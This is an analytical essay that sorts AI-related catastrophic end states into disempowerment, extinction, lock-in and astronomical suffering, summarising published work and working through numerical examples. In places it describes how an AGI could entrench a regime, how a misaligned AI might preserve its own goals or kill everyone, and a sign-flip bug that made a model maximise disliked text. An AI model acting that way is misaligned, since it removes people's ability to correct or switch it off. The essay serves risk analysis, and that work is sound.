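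People could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state at the same time. They could lose their jobs and then their part in business decisions. AI-generated material could come to dominate culture, and an AI-run state could work efficiently without needing its citizens to take part. Losses in one area would make it harder to resist losses in the others, since wealth buys political influence and culture shapes how people vote. Every step might look sensible to the people taking it. For example, a company might replace its managers with better software to keep up with its competitors.

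Kulveit and colleagues count people as disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today and still make decisions about their own lives, but have less and less effect on where society is heading. Under absolute disempowerment, they might struggle to meet even their basic needs. At the extreme, people might be unable to keep themselves alive, so gradual disempowerment could end in extinction even if nothing attacked them.

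A gradual extinction would still have to reach everybody. Farmers might lose their land to companies that could pay more for it to build data centres. But some people grow their own food on land that nobody else wants, and anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how they would die out too. The case for gradual disempowerment is stronger than the case for gradual extinction because it doesn't depend on that explanation.

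Forecasts that start from disasters will miss this route altogether. The Sienickis divide the total risk into two parts. Let $E$ mean that humanity reaches at least one of the three endpoints, and let $C$ be an AI catastrophe on the scale of civilization. Then

$$P(E) = P(C)\,P(E \mid C) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a catastrophe, 30% of these catastrophes lead to a permanent endpoint, and there is a further 5% chance of reaching one gradually. The total chance of a permanent endpoint is then 3% plus 5%, or 8%. Someone who studied only catastrophes would report 3%.

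### What would show that the loss is permanent?

Neither the passage of time nor a very low level of influence proves that a loss is permanent. A century of powerlessness would show only that nobody had restored people's influence yet. The Sienickis add that even a well-founded estimate that recovery is unlikely doesn't make a loss irreversible. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why no realistic path to recovery remains.

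Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have in different parts of society, and they leave open where any tipping points lie. Such measurements would be useful, but they wouldn't show whether a loss could be reversed. For example, AI might produce 90% of one country's output while people there regularly practised running essential services without it. In another country, AI might produce only 40%, but no hospital could open without it. People in the second country might find it harder to regain control.

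As the Sienickis point out, an organization can have both the legal authority and the physical means to switch off an AI system and still find it very hard to do so, because it has no workable alternative. Independent backup systems, people who still have the necessary skills and rehearsed procedures all make switching off more realistic. A government could test whether it can manage without AI by running a region's hospitals without it for a week. If that worked, at least one way back would be open. Even repeated failures wouldn't prove that disempowerment was permanent, though a single successful reversal would prove that it wasn't.

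*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that people wouldn't let things get that far. It argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. When technology threatens people's livelihoods, they organize. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830–34, and unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than the machine-breakers were.

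Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", because countries adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over how companies use AI. This seems a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be global, since humanity would still have some influence if even one large country kept its people in charge. But that country would have to keep up with the others, and it might not be able to if the economic route to dominance that Forethought describes is realistic.

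I find the case against permanence weaker.

The Luddites and the Swing rioters had little lasting effect, as Jedlička acknowledges. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. They also expect AI-assisted security forces to keep any revolution in check. Jedlička also suggests that people whose jobs depend on AI might form a powerful group that defends it, making control harder to regain. Resistance might make the loss of influence slower and more violent without preventing it. It would also provide evidence of whether people still have influence, because they have not lost all of it as long as protests and new laws change how AI is used.

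### If machines replace humans, is humanity extinct?

Extinction seems easier to recognize than disempowerment because in principle it requires only counting the humans left alive, though this depends on who counts as human. An AI civilization that killed and replaced every human could still be "humanity" in Bostrom's broad sense, which covers intelligent life, meaning life capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture.

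Bostrom uses such a broad definition because future humans might change themselves so much that they were no longer *Homo sapiens*. He thinks this could be a very good thing, and that permanently ruling it out might even be an existential catastrophe. But the definition doesn't distinguish between people who choose to change themselves and people whom machines replace by force.

Bostrom doesn't seem to apply the definition literally. He considers whether another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humanity died out, and warns that it might lack the qualities we have reason to value. That species would also be intelligent life from Earth, yet he still describes humanity as extinct. He seems to assume some kind of continuity between humanity and its successors, but the definition doesn't say what kind. It is unclear whether AI systems built by humans and trained on human writing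 would be continuous enough.

Other sources define "humanity" differently. Ord, quoted by Carlsmith, says it should include any new kinds of moral agents we create. Moral agents are beings that can act for moral reasons, so intelligent machines that cannot do this would not count. The Sienickis count only *Homo sapiens*. They classify the species' disappearance as an existential catastrophe because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects. They note that anyone who thinks successors could carry those prospects forward would have to define continuity and revise the classification.

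The choice of definition changes the totals. In the earlier example, there was a 3% chance that no humans would be left alive. Suppose that in a third of those cases, conscious machines replace humanity and live extremely good lives. The chance of biological extinction is still 3%, but if the machines count as humanity, the chance of extinction is 2%. If their civilization also fulfils humanity's potential, the total risk of existential catastrophe falls from 8% to 7%. The choice of definition doesn't affect how likely anyone living today is to be killed.

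It is clearer to ask first whether any humans are still alive, and then whether whatever replaced them is valuable. People who disagree about machine consciousness can still agree on the answer to the first question.

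## Is lock-in a separate end state or a feature of all of them?

Lock-in means that some state of affairs becomes permanent or nearly so, which makes it harder to classify than extinction or disempowerment. It can be read as a separate bad future, such as a regime that nobody can remove or a set of moral views that nobody will ever revise. It can also be read as the permanence that makes any end state existential, since extinction and disempowerment count as end states only if nobody can reverse them.

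Some writers treat lock-in as a separate end state, and others treat it as a feature of all of them. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson mentions extinction, collapse and stagnation as things to prevent, then treats "value lock-in" as a further concern. Ord takes the second view. He describes losing humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and a world without humans is one of those futures.

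If lock-in just means permanence, it overlaps with extinction and disempowerment, because every outcome in those two classes is also permanent. Lock-in is a separate class only if it is defined more narrowly, as an outcome in which humans survive and at least some of them keep real influence, but their values or the distribution of power among them stop changing.

### What exactly becomes permanent?

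*What is lock-in* quotes a definition that counts any property of the world as locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time, which would include the Moon's orbit. *Here Are The Pathways*, from the organisation Formation Research, defines lock-in more narrowly as some feature of the world, typically a bad element of human culture, becoming stable for centuries or longer.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a state society can't leave, although in some of the most important cases the rulers could change things but never want to. An event can also settle the direction of history without fixing any particular condition. For example, if either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after someone builds a superintelligence, the winner's system of government might later change beyond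 recognition, but which country won could still affect how good the future is.

The best definition of lock-in MacAskill knows of comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. This makes lock-in a matter of degree. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly because of developments other than extinction or AI takeover.

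Anyone who talks about lock-in has to say which feature is locked in. Extinction locks in the absence of humans, but another civilization may replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances are 50%, some other civilization would replace ours in 75% of cases.

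Permanence alone doesn't make something an existential catastrophe either. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a totalitarian regime that permanently seizes 1% of all resources. That is lock-in, and terrible for anyone living under the regime, but the other 99% could still support a good future. So the second reading should also require the loss to be drastic, as Bostrom's definition does.

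### Locking in power and locking in values

Power is locked in when the same people or institutions stay in control permanently, and values are locked in when whoever is in control always acts on the same goals. The two often occur together. An army of obedient robots, for example, helps a dictator stay in power and means he never has to compromise with supporters who want something else.

But either can happen without the other. A dictator whom nobody can remove might reconsider his views, or even give up power, though MacAskill thinks a dictator would be less likely to reflect at length, because nobody could make him justify his opinions, and might well want to keep power indefinitely. If parents everywhere could choose their children's moral beliefs, and most chose their own, governments would still lose elections, but one generation's moral views might last forever. The physicist Max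 Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it could end even while everyone can still vote.

MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important than the survival of any regime. His example is the Founding Fathers of the United States, who died about two centuries ago but whose liberal values have lasted, in modified form, for 250 years. If the United States won a race to superintelligence and built those values into permanent institutions, the founders would have shaped the distant future without having any power in it.

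### Would locking in good institutions be a catastrophe?

Under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, lock-in can be good or bad. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 100 units or nothing, and a world government then locks in institutions that guarantee a future worth 60. The best possible outcome has fallen from 100 to 60, but the expected value has risen from 50 to 60. Someone who defines existential catastrophe as a loss of potential has to decide whether losing 40% of it is drastic enough to count. Under the alternative definition that Greaves discusses, a loss of expected value, this lock-in is not a catastrophe.

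It is hard to know which institutions are good. Grey and Segerie ask what would have happened if people had trained advanced AI systems in the 1960s, when many would have seen nothing wrong with moral defects that are obvious now. They also point out that abolishing slavery and giving women the vote required shifts in power. The original US Constitution protected slavery, so enforcing it perfectly would have been a disaster for millions of people.

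The ability to correct mistakes is a better candidate for permanence. A constitution could permanently guarantee free debate and fair elections while leaving almost everything else open. Even this could go wrong if it guaranteed one vote for every person and a court later ruled that conscious AI systems were people. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that giving each copy of an AI a vote would hand most political power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. The voting rule would be locked in, even though it was sensible only when new voters took eighteen years to grow up.

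### How could anything last that long?

Regimes and moral codes have kept changing throughout history, which is good reason to doubt that lock-in is possible. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as a weak point in his argument that this may be the most important century in history, and calls his discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy".

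MacAskill replies that past change had causes that technology could remove. Rulers died, and they could not choose the next generation's values or build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. Inventions, disasters, rebellions and foreign rivals also upset their plans.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. MacAskill summarizes how, according to *AGI and Lock-in*, a dominant power could use it to preserve a constitution indefinitely:

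1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give it control of the state, or build all military and police robots so that they obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't.
3. Store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, reload the original AGI and have it check that they still have the same goals.

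The first step fails if the developers can't reliably give an AGI the goal they intend. The AGI might then use the remaining steps to preserve its own goals, which would still be lock-in. The second step fails if a rival keeps an independent army or an insider plants a hidden way to take control of the robots. The third protects the AGI from fire and war, but it also preserves any mistakes. The fourth may not settle questions that the drafters never considered, such as whether a copied mind inherits its original's property.

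Without a dominant power, two countries could sign a treaty that AI systems enforce, perhaps forever, even if both countries came to regret it. Each side would have to verify that the treaty bound all of the other's military AI, so a single secret drone factory could defeat the plan. A country could also lock in its own constitution, but only for as long as it kept its share of world power.

Lock-in could also come from replacing or altering people. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy his mind onto computers, every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could have been Stalin. Copies could still change their minds or fall out with each other, but people may eventually be able to modify themselves so that they never again doubt a religion or a party. That would threaten the long-term future mainly if those people also held power for a very long time. A regime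 might also design its citizens to support it, and then it would no longer need to spy on them. This would fail if the designers misjudged how the citizens' preferences would develop, or if rival groups designed citizens with different preferences.

Until then, a regime might rely on surveillance and lie detection to find dissenters, although MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the same tools could expose people plotting a coup. They also describe how a small economic lead could turn into dominance. Suppose that two economies follow the same path, $E(t) = e^{t^2}$, but one is a single period ahead. The ratio between them is then

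$$\frac{e^{(t+1)^2}}{e^{t^2}} = e^{2t+1}$$

which is about 20 when $t = 1$ and about 150 when $t = 2$. This depends on growth itself speeding up. With ordinary exponential growth, $E(t) = e^t$, the leader would stay about 2.7 times as large and never pull further ahead.

Lock-in doesn't require a single winner. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, many powers could keep what they had indefinitely. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, because someone eventually invented a way past them. MacAskill thinks a defensive advantage might last once there was little left to invent. Distances between stars may also favour defenders. If so, the first groups to reach other star systems might keep them for good, and the rules for dividing up space would matter a great deal. Those groups could still lose their territory if attacking across such distances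 took few resources.

A regime would not need all of these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of failure falls. If each stage has a 10% chance of failing, the regime has about a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or roughly 10,000 years, and would almost certainly fall eventually. If the chance of failure starts at 10% but halves at every stage, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling.

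### Can a society lock itself in by accident?

Most of these mechanisms need somebody who wants to control the future. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one that doesn't. Language models learn from what people write, people pick up beliefs from the models, and newer models learn from those people. If people and models each treat the other as an independent source, they will count the same evidence again and again.

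In their mathematical model, a group of $N$ agents tries to estimate an unknown number. At each step, every agent takes a noisy measurement and combines its own evidence with the beliefs of the agents it trusts, giving more weight to confident beliefs. The general theorem uses a matrix of how much each agent trusts each other agent. Its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, shows whether a belief grows or fades as it circulates. If the radius is below 1, everyone converges on the truth with probability 1. If it is above 1, at least one agent has no chance of doing so. (The printed theorem uses the symbol for an agent's private estimate, but private estimates average ever more measurements and always converge on the truth. It must be about the beliefs that agents form after hearing from others.)

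The case that matters here has one AI and $N-1$ people who talk only to the AI. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group locks in a false belief if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 101 agents, there are 100 people and one AI. If both weights are 0.1, the left side is $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$, which just misses the threshold, so the group still finds the truth. If both are 0.11, the left side is 1.21, so the weight of old evidence grows by 21% each time it travels from the AI to the people and back. After 50 round trips, it counts nearly 14,000 times as heavily as it did at the start. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, which is too slow to offset this growth, so the random errors in the early ones never average out.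 If both weights are 0.09, the weight of old evidence shrinks by 19% on each round trip, and the group finds the truth.

This condition is harder to meet than it sounds. People need to give the AI only slightly more than a tenth of the weight they give themselves, but the AI must also give each of the 100 people that much weight. If it merely averaged them, with $\lambda_1 = 0.01$, lock-in would require $\lambda_2 > 1$, meaning that people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as groups get larger. The theorem also rules out only convergence on exactly the right number, so the "false" belief could be 20.1 when the answer is 20.

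They also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and the legacy of the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority" that they believed was an expert, but it was another copy of the same model summarizing their own opinions. In all four simulations, opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions on Ginsburg's legacy started out split, with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. The agents never received any new evidence, so the simulations don't show whether facts could have broken the consensus.

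The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. Qiu and colleagues arranged the concepts in these conversations into a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches, and measured how widely people's messages ranged across it. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. They also tested whether the trend in diversity turned downwards when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could study. Among the heaviest users, all six measures indicated a loss of diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

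Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. A new version might, for instance, change what people use the model for without changing what they believe.

None of this comes close to showing that a civilization could get stuck forever. In the mathematical model, the false belief is permanent because the agents never notice that they are hearing their own opinions repeated back to them. Real people might notice, and they can check facts. AI systems can also learn from sources other than people. People eventually gave up one of the paper's own examples of a shared false belief, that the Sun goes round the Earth, though only after well over a thousand years. The theorem is also about a quantity with a true value, so it applies less directly to moral views.

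The result is more worrying when combined with the deliberate mechanisms, because feedback between people and AI might only need to keep a mistaken belief popular until somebody writes it into a constitution that an AGI will enforce.

### When lock-in is a cause

When Grey and Segerie classify risks by cause, they list value lock-in as a systemic risk, alongside mass unemployment and the concentration of power. They define it as values or procedures becoming so entrenched that they resist change, which is weaker than permanence. But when they classify risks by severity, they count a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential outcome. They also say that concentrated power can lead to value lock-in. They therefore use the term for a cause of catastrophe and for something very close to the catastrophe itself.

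*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) treats value lock-in as a step toward the end state of disempowerment. In its scenario, governments build the values of 2026 into the AI systems that allocate resources. By 2050 people's values have changed, but the systems still follow the old ones, and officials no longer have the skills to challenge them. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, uses "lock-in" for something milder, such as infrastructure and supply chains that are difficult and expensive to change once they exist, though a country can escape that kind of lock-in by paying for new power stations.

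These uses are compatible if "locking in" means the process and "locked in" means the resulting condition. The process is part of the pathway, and people can interrupt it, for example by refusing to give an AI system control of the police. The condition is an end state only if it is permanent or nearly so. In Sahoo's scenario, as long as officials in 2030 could still rewrite the systems' goals, values would be in the process of being locked in, but the world would not yet be locked in.

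## Where does suffering on an astronomical scale fit?

Extinction, disempowerment and lock-in are defined by who is alive, who is in charge and whether any of that can change, not by how anyone feels. A future in which trillions of digital minds live in agony could belong to any of these classes or to none, and the labels would leave out the suffering, which is the worst thing about it. The category of s-risks, or risks of astronomical suffering, covers such futures.

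### A level beyond death

Bostrom's grid plots how widely a catastrophe spreads against how badly it affects people. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, extend the severity axis. They call the level of death "terminal" and fill in the "hellish" level beyond it, which Bostrom had only suggested. They include this level because people commonly think some fates are worse than death. For one person, a stolen car is endurable, death is terminal, and long torture followed by death is hellish. For the whole world, the three levels are a thinner ozone layer, extinction and a "global hellscape".

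As evidence that such fates exist, Sotala and Gloor cite a study of hospital patients with severe illnesses. Most of them rated being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. These patients were judging conditions in advance, but some people who actually live with serious conditions have chosen euthanasia where the law allows it. None of this tells us how to judge a world in which some people are in that state and others are happy. For that, Sotala and Gloor define three outcomes:

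- In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of the population at some point in time suffers hellishly, and the total overwhelms all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a net suffering outcome, more people at some point in time have lives filled mostly with suffering than have lives filled mostly with happiness.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the same is true of all the people who will ever live, added together.

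They also cite an estimate that a single star could support $10^{25}$ minds. Suppose that one star does, and that one mind in a million is in constant agony while the rest are happy. Then $10^{19}$ minds are in agony, which is about 100 million times the number of humans who have ever lived, so this is an astronomical suffering outcome. But the happy minds outnumber the others by almost a million to one. If the proportions stay the same in every generation, it is neither a net nor a pan-generational net suffering outcome. (Counting every wild animal that has ever lived would raise the bar, perhaps enormously if insects can suffer, and the example would then need more stars.)

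The two "net" definitions count lives but set no minimum scale. A dying colony of ten people, six of them miserable, is a net suffering outcome, even though the suffering is not astronomical.

More importantly for this classification, astronomical suffering is an end state only if it lasts, and none of the three definitions requires it to. Sotala and Gloor introduce the third as a world "locked into" conditions that never improve, but their definition only adds up lives. If the tormented people whom Greaves's sadist creates outnumber all the happy people who ever live, the result is a pan-generational net suffering outcome, even though the world later returns to normal.

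### Astronomical compared with what?

Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk by comparing future suffering with all the suffering on Earth so far. A year earlier, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), Gloor and David Althaus defined s-risks as risks of events that bring about "cosmically significant" amounts of suffering. By "significant" they meant relative to the suffering we should expect in the future and could do something about.

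An event can meet one definition without meeting the other. Suppose we expect $10^{30}$ minds to suffer severely in the future, and we could influence all of this suffering. An event that made another $10^{19}$ suffer would cause far more suffering than human history has contained, but would add only one part in 100 billion to the expected total, so it would meet the 2017 definition but not the 2016 one. If we expected almost no future suffering, a much smaller event could meet the 2016 definition without coming close to the 2017 one.

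The 2016 yardstick also depends on how likely the event is. Suppose an event has probability $p$ and would cause an amount of suffering $N$, and that we expect an amount $b$ from everything else. The expected total is $pN + b$, so the event is larger than the expectation by a factor of

$$\frac{N}{pN + b} \le \frac{1}{p}$$

The more likely an event is, the less its suffering can exceed the expected total. An event with a 1% chance can cause at most 100 times that total, and one with a 50% chance at most twice. Althaus and Gloor don't say what multiple would be enough.

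Their definition makes sense for someone deciding what to work on, since there's little point in preventing suffering that is trivial next to what other work could prevent. The 2017 definition seems better for sorting end states because it compares them with the past, which is fixed, so a future doesn't change class whenever somebody revises a forecast.

### Suffering with or without extinction

*Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, on the discussion site LessWrong, sorts AI catastrophes by whether humans go extinct and whether there is immense suffering. The table below follows that layout.

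| | Humans are extinct | Humans survive |
|---|---|---|
| **Astronomical suffering** | A misaligned AI kills everyone and simulates many suffering alien civilizations | People settle the galaxy and rely on vast numbers of suffering digital workers |
| **No astronomical suffering** | A misaligned AI kills everyone and creates no minds that suffer | A misaligned AI keeps humans as "pets" |

The top right example differs from LessWrong's, in which an AI fills the universe with severe suffering. That would presumably leave no room for humans, so LessWrong's example seems to belong on the left.

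Either humans or AI systems could be in charge in the top right box. Sotala and Gloor imagine developers who tell the first superintelligence to give every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Humans would then have more power than ever before, but if one person in a million used their planet or galaxy to torture digital minds, a population of eight billion would produce 8,000 places of torture.

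Alternatively, a ruling AI system could care about humans but nothing else. It might keep people comfortable while building huge numbers of workers that feel pain. Sotala and Gloor call such workers "suffering subroutines". Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, so it may be the simplest way to do that. The workers might also feel little pleasure to make up for the pain. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing in fear, while joy leads to play, which builds a wide range of skills and resources. An AI building narrow, obedient workers might therefore have a use for fear but not for joy. This is speculative, since the theory is about humans and an AI might be able to control its workers without giving them feelings.

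Someone who looked only at the humans in these two futures might find nothing wrong. Suffering therefore works better as a second label than as a fourth category beside extinction, disempowerment and lock-in. A description of an end state should include what happened to humans and, separately, how much suffering there is.

### Does an s-risk have to be an existential risk?

LessWrong treats s-risks as existential risks, on the grounds that they threaten to destroy humanity's potential, and Grey and Segerie call them a special class of existential risks. This classification fits a future that consists mostly of misery, but not one in which nearly everything apart from the suffering goes well.

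Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates $10^{25}$ unhappy beings in a future that already contains $10^{35}$ happy ones. They count this as an s-risk but not an existential risk, except in the weak sense that the future would have been slightly better if the unhappy beings had been happy. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, reports that people who study s-risks generally count such mixed futures as s-risks if they contain vast amounts of severe suffering.

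Greaves's test compares the loss of expected value with the loss from extinction, and it shows how much the two ideas can differ. If each happy life is worth 1 and each unhappy life is worth −1, the event loses one ten-billionth of the future's value. To reach even her lower threshold of 50%, each unhappy life would have to be as bad as five billion happy lives are good. On some moral views, extreme suffering does carry that much weight, or no amount of happiness can make up for it, so the event is an existential catastrophe.

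There are s-risks that most people wouldn't count as existential, and many existential risks, such as a painless extinction, involve no astronomical suffering. Humanity could avoid every existential catastrophe and still allow far more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth, because a very large civilization could cause that much with a tiny fraction of its resources.

### Sorting s-risks by cause

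*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) divides s-risks into three kinds. An incidental s-risk arises when an efficient way of achieving some goal happens to cause suffering. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example, since farmers want cheap meat and the animals' misery is a by-product. Similarly, a future AI system might run simulations containing sentient minds to study human psychology, or a company might sell such simulations as games.

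An agential s-risk arises when somebody intends the harm, out of sadism, hatred of another group or a desire for revenge. It could also arise in a war if one side threatened to create suffering to make the other give in. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. For instance, wild animals might be suffering on many planets. Baumann finds this kind less worrying, partly because nobody has seen any sign of life elsewhere.

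Baumann says this typology sorts by mechanism, so it is a pathway-first scheme within a class defined by outcome. If animals are starving and eating each other on a million planets, the s-risk is natural if life evolved there by itself and incidental if people brought it there while making the planets habitable. The animals' experience could be identical in both cases, but the distinction matters for prevention because people could decide not to spread wildlife, whereas they would have to intervene to stop suffering that arose without them.

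In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni warns that settling space to help distant animals would also put humans in a position to cause incidental and agential s-risks there.

The boundary between intended and incidental harm can also be unclear. An AI system that tortures simulated minds to blackmail a compassionate rival causes harm deliberately, so the case is agential. But the system may care no more about suffering in itself than a factory farmer does, in which case it would have no reason to hurt anyone if the rival could not be blackmailed.

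Baumann mentions other ways to divide s-risks, including by whether the victims are humans, animals or artificial minds. That division would be closer to a classification by end state because it describes who suffers rather than how the suffering began.

### Safeguards against suffering in particular

Sotala and Gloor think general work on alignment, which aims to give AI systems the goals people intend, would help prevent s-risks, since most people don't want astronomical suffering. They also propose two safeguards aimed specifically at suffering. Both are based on the idea that it should be easier to stop an AI from creating a terrible future than to get it to create an excellent one.

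The first is a fallback goal. Developers would give the AI an ambitious main goal and a simpler one that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. The fallback might be something like buying time for people to work out what they want. Developers would have to agree on the checks and make sure the switch happens when it should. They would also have to choose the fallback carefully. If it were "reduce suffering", a rival AI could create suffering, or threaten to, to control the AI with that goal.

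The second safeguard is to design AI systems so that no small error could make them maximize suffering. Suppose an AI scores a wonderful world at 100, an empty universe at 0 and a world of torture at −100. A misplaced minus sign would make it rank the world of torture highest. Sotala and Gloor describe a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to avoid this by never giving an AI a complete description of human values. An AI that couldn't tell torture from emptiness would have no reason to aim for torture, whatever sign its goal had. It would also be harder to blackmail with threats of suffering. But it would lack the information needed to build the best possible future.

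A mistake of this kind has already happened on a small scale. DiGiovanni describes how OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made the model produce as much of that text as it could.

DiGiovanni calls this sort of failure a "near miss" and is less confident than Sotala and Gloor that general alignment work helps. Most goals an AI might have don't concern suffering, so a badly misaligned AI would have no particular reason to cause it. An almost aligned AI treats suffering as extremely important, and it would be much more dangerous if it tried to increase suffering instead of reducing it. Well-aligned AI could also serve a sadist, or people who don't care about digital minds. But leaving AI misaligned would be a poor safeguard, because an indifferent AI might still create workers that suffer.

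DiGiovanni puts more hope in research on how AI systems can avoid destructive conflicts with each other. One idea is to give an AI a "surrogate goal", a change to its preferences that makes conflict less harmful. For example, an AI might care about the destruction of some worthless object as much as it cares about torture. A blackmailer could then threaten to destroy the object instead, and nobody would suffer if the threat were carried out.

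### Are s-risks too unlikely to matter?

The answer depends heavily on how "s-risk" is defined, according to *S-risks*, a guide from the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours. If the future population is enormous, it could quite easily contain more suffering than Earth's whole history, even if most people's lives are good. But people often use "s-risk" to mean an outcome worse than extinction, which 80,000 Hours guesses is very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction. DiGiovanni, who favours work on s-risks, also thinks the worst ones are much less likely than extinction.

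There are good reasons to doubt that suffering on this scale will happen, since nobody has direct evidence of it and few people want to cause it. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument that people are "not evil, just lazy". On this view, farmers keep animals in cruel conditions because it is cheap, and they would stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper, just as machines have already reduced the demand for forced labour. They reply that efficiency could also favour suffering. Anxious digital workers might be more productive than happy ones, and competition could then spread anxiety even if nobody wanted it.

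Another objection, from Carl Shulman, is that advanced civilizations might devote some of their resources to producing as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. If even slightly more went to this than to producing suffering, happiness could outweigh suffering overall. This is an argument against net suffering, but the amount of suffering could still be astronomical even if there were more happiness.

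The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* addresses a more general objection, that people who worry about s-risks are basing their decisions on a tiny probability of something enormous. The usual illustration is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for $100 and promises an infinite sum tomorrow. If any chance of an infinite payment is worth $100, you have to hand over the money. The Center accepts that ignoring extremely small probabilities may be a sensible response, but argues that the probability of an s-risk isn't that small.

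One of its reasons is that s-risks could come about in many ways. If there are ten independent ways, each with a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.999^{10}$, or about 1%. This supports the argument only if the individual chances aren't negligible. With ten ways that each have a one-in-a-billion chance, the total is still only about one in 100 million.

The argument therefore needs evidence that at least some of the ways are realistic, and the Center for Reducing Suffering offers precedents. Tyrants have tortured people deliberately, farms and wars have caused immense suffering as a side effect, and animals suffered in the wild long before humans existed. New technology could make each of these worse, and a larger population would mean more potential victims. I think these precedents are reason enough not to treat s-risks like the mugger's promise, but they don't give even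 a rough probability. They all occurred on one planet, and the main dispute is whether such suffering could spread across many.

### Can digital minds suffer?

Much of the scale comes from digital minds. The estimate of $10^{25}$ minds around one star, for example, is for minds running on computers. If computers can't feel anything, those minds couldn't suffer.

In *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem* (Vinding, 2021), the philosopher David Pearce doubts that digital computers can be sentient. He thinks many people believe in digital sentience because a computer could in principle perform any well-defined mental task that a human can. But performing a task doesn't show that the computer feels anything. The binding problem is the question of how separate processes in a brain combine into one unified experience, and Pearce thinks ordinary digital computers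 can't achieve this unity. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI also rejects AI sentience, stating that AI systems do not feel joy or pain, according to the 2026 newsletter *Functional emotions and the Pope’s encyclical on AI*.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in fields including AI, philosophy and forecasting. Their median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience, are possible in principle and a 65% chance that someone will create one by 2100. The experts thought brain simulations were the type most likely to be capable of experience, though they expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems.

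These figures probably overstate expert confidence, because people who take digital minds seriously were more likely to be in the sample, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge. Digital minds could also have subjective experience without suffering. The experts disagreed about whether their lives would be good or bad overall, but leaned slightly towards good. Some expected developers to design digital minds for well-being, while others worried about mistreatment and about suffering during training.

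The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that s-risks don't all depend on digital minds. Even if computers can't feel, factory farms could expand to feed a civilization spread across many planets, and oppressive governments could lock in their rule. That is true, but animals and people need food, air and somewhere to live, so it would be much harder to reach the numbers possible with digital minds. Proof that computers can't suffer would therefore remove most of the largest s-risks.

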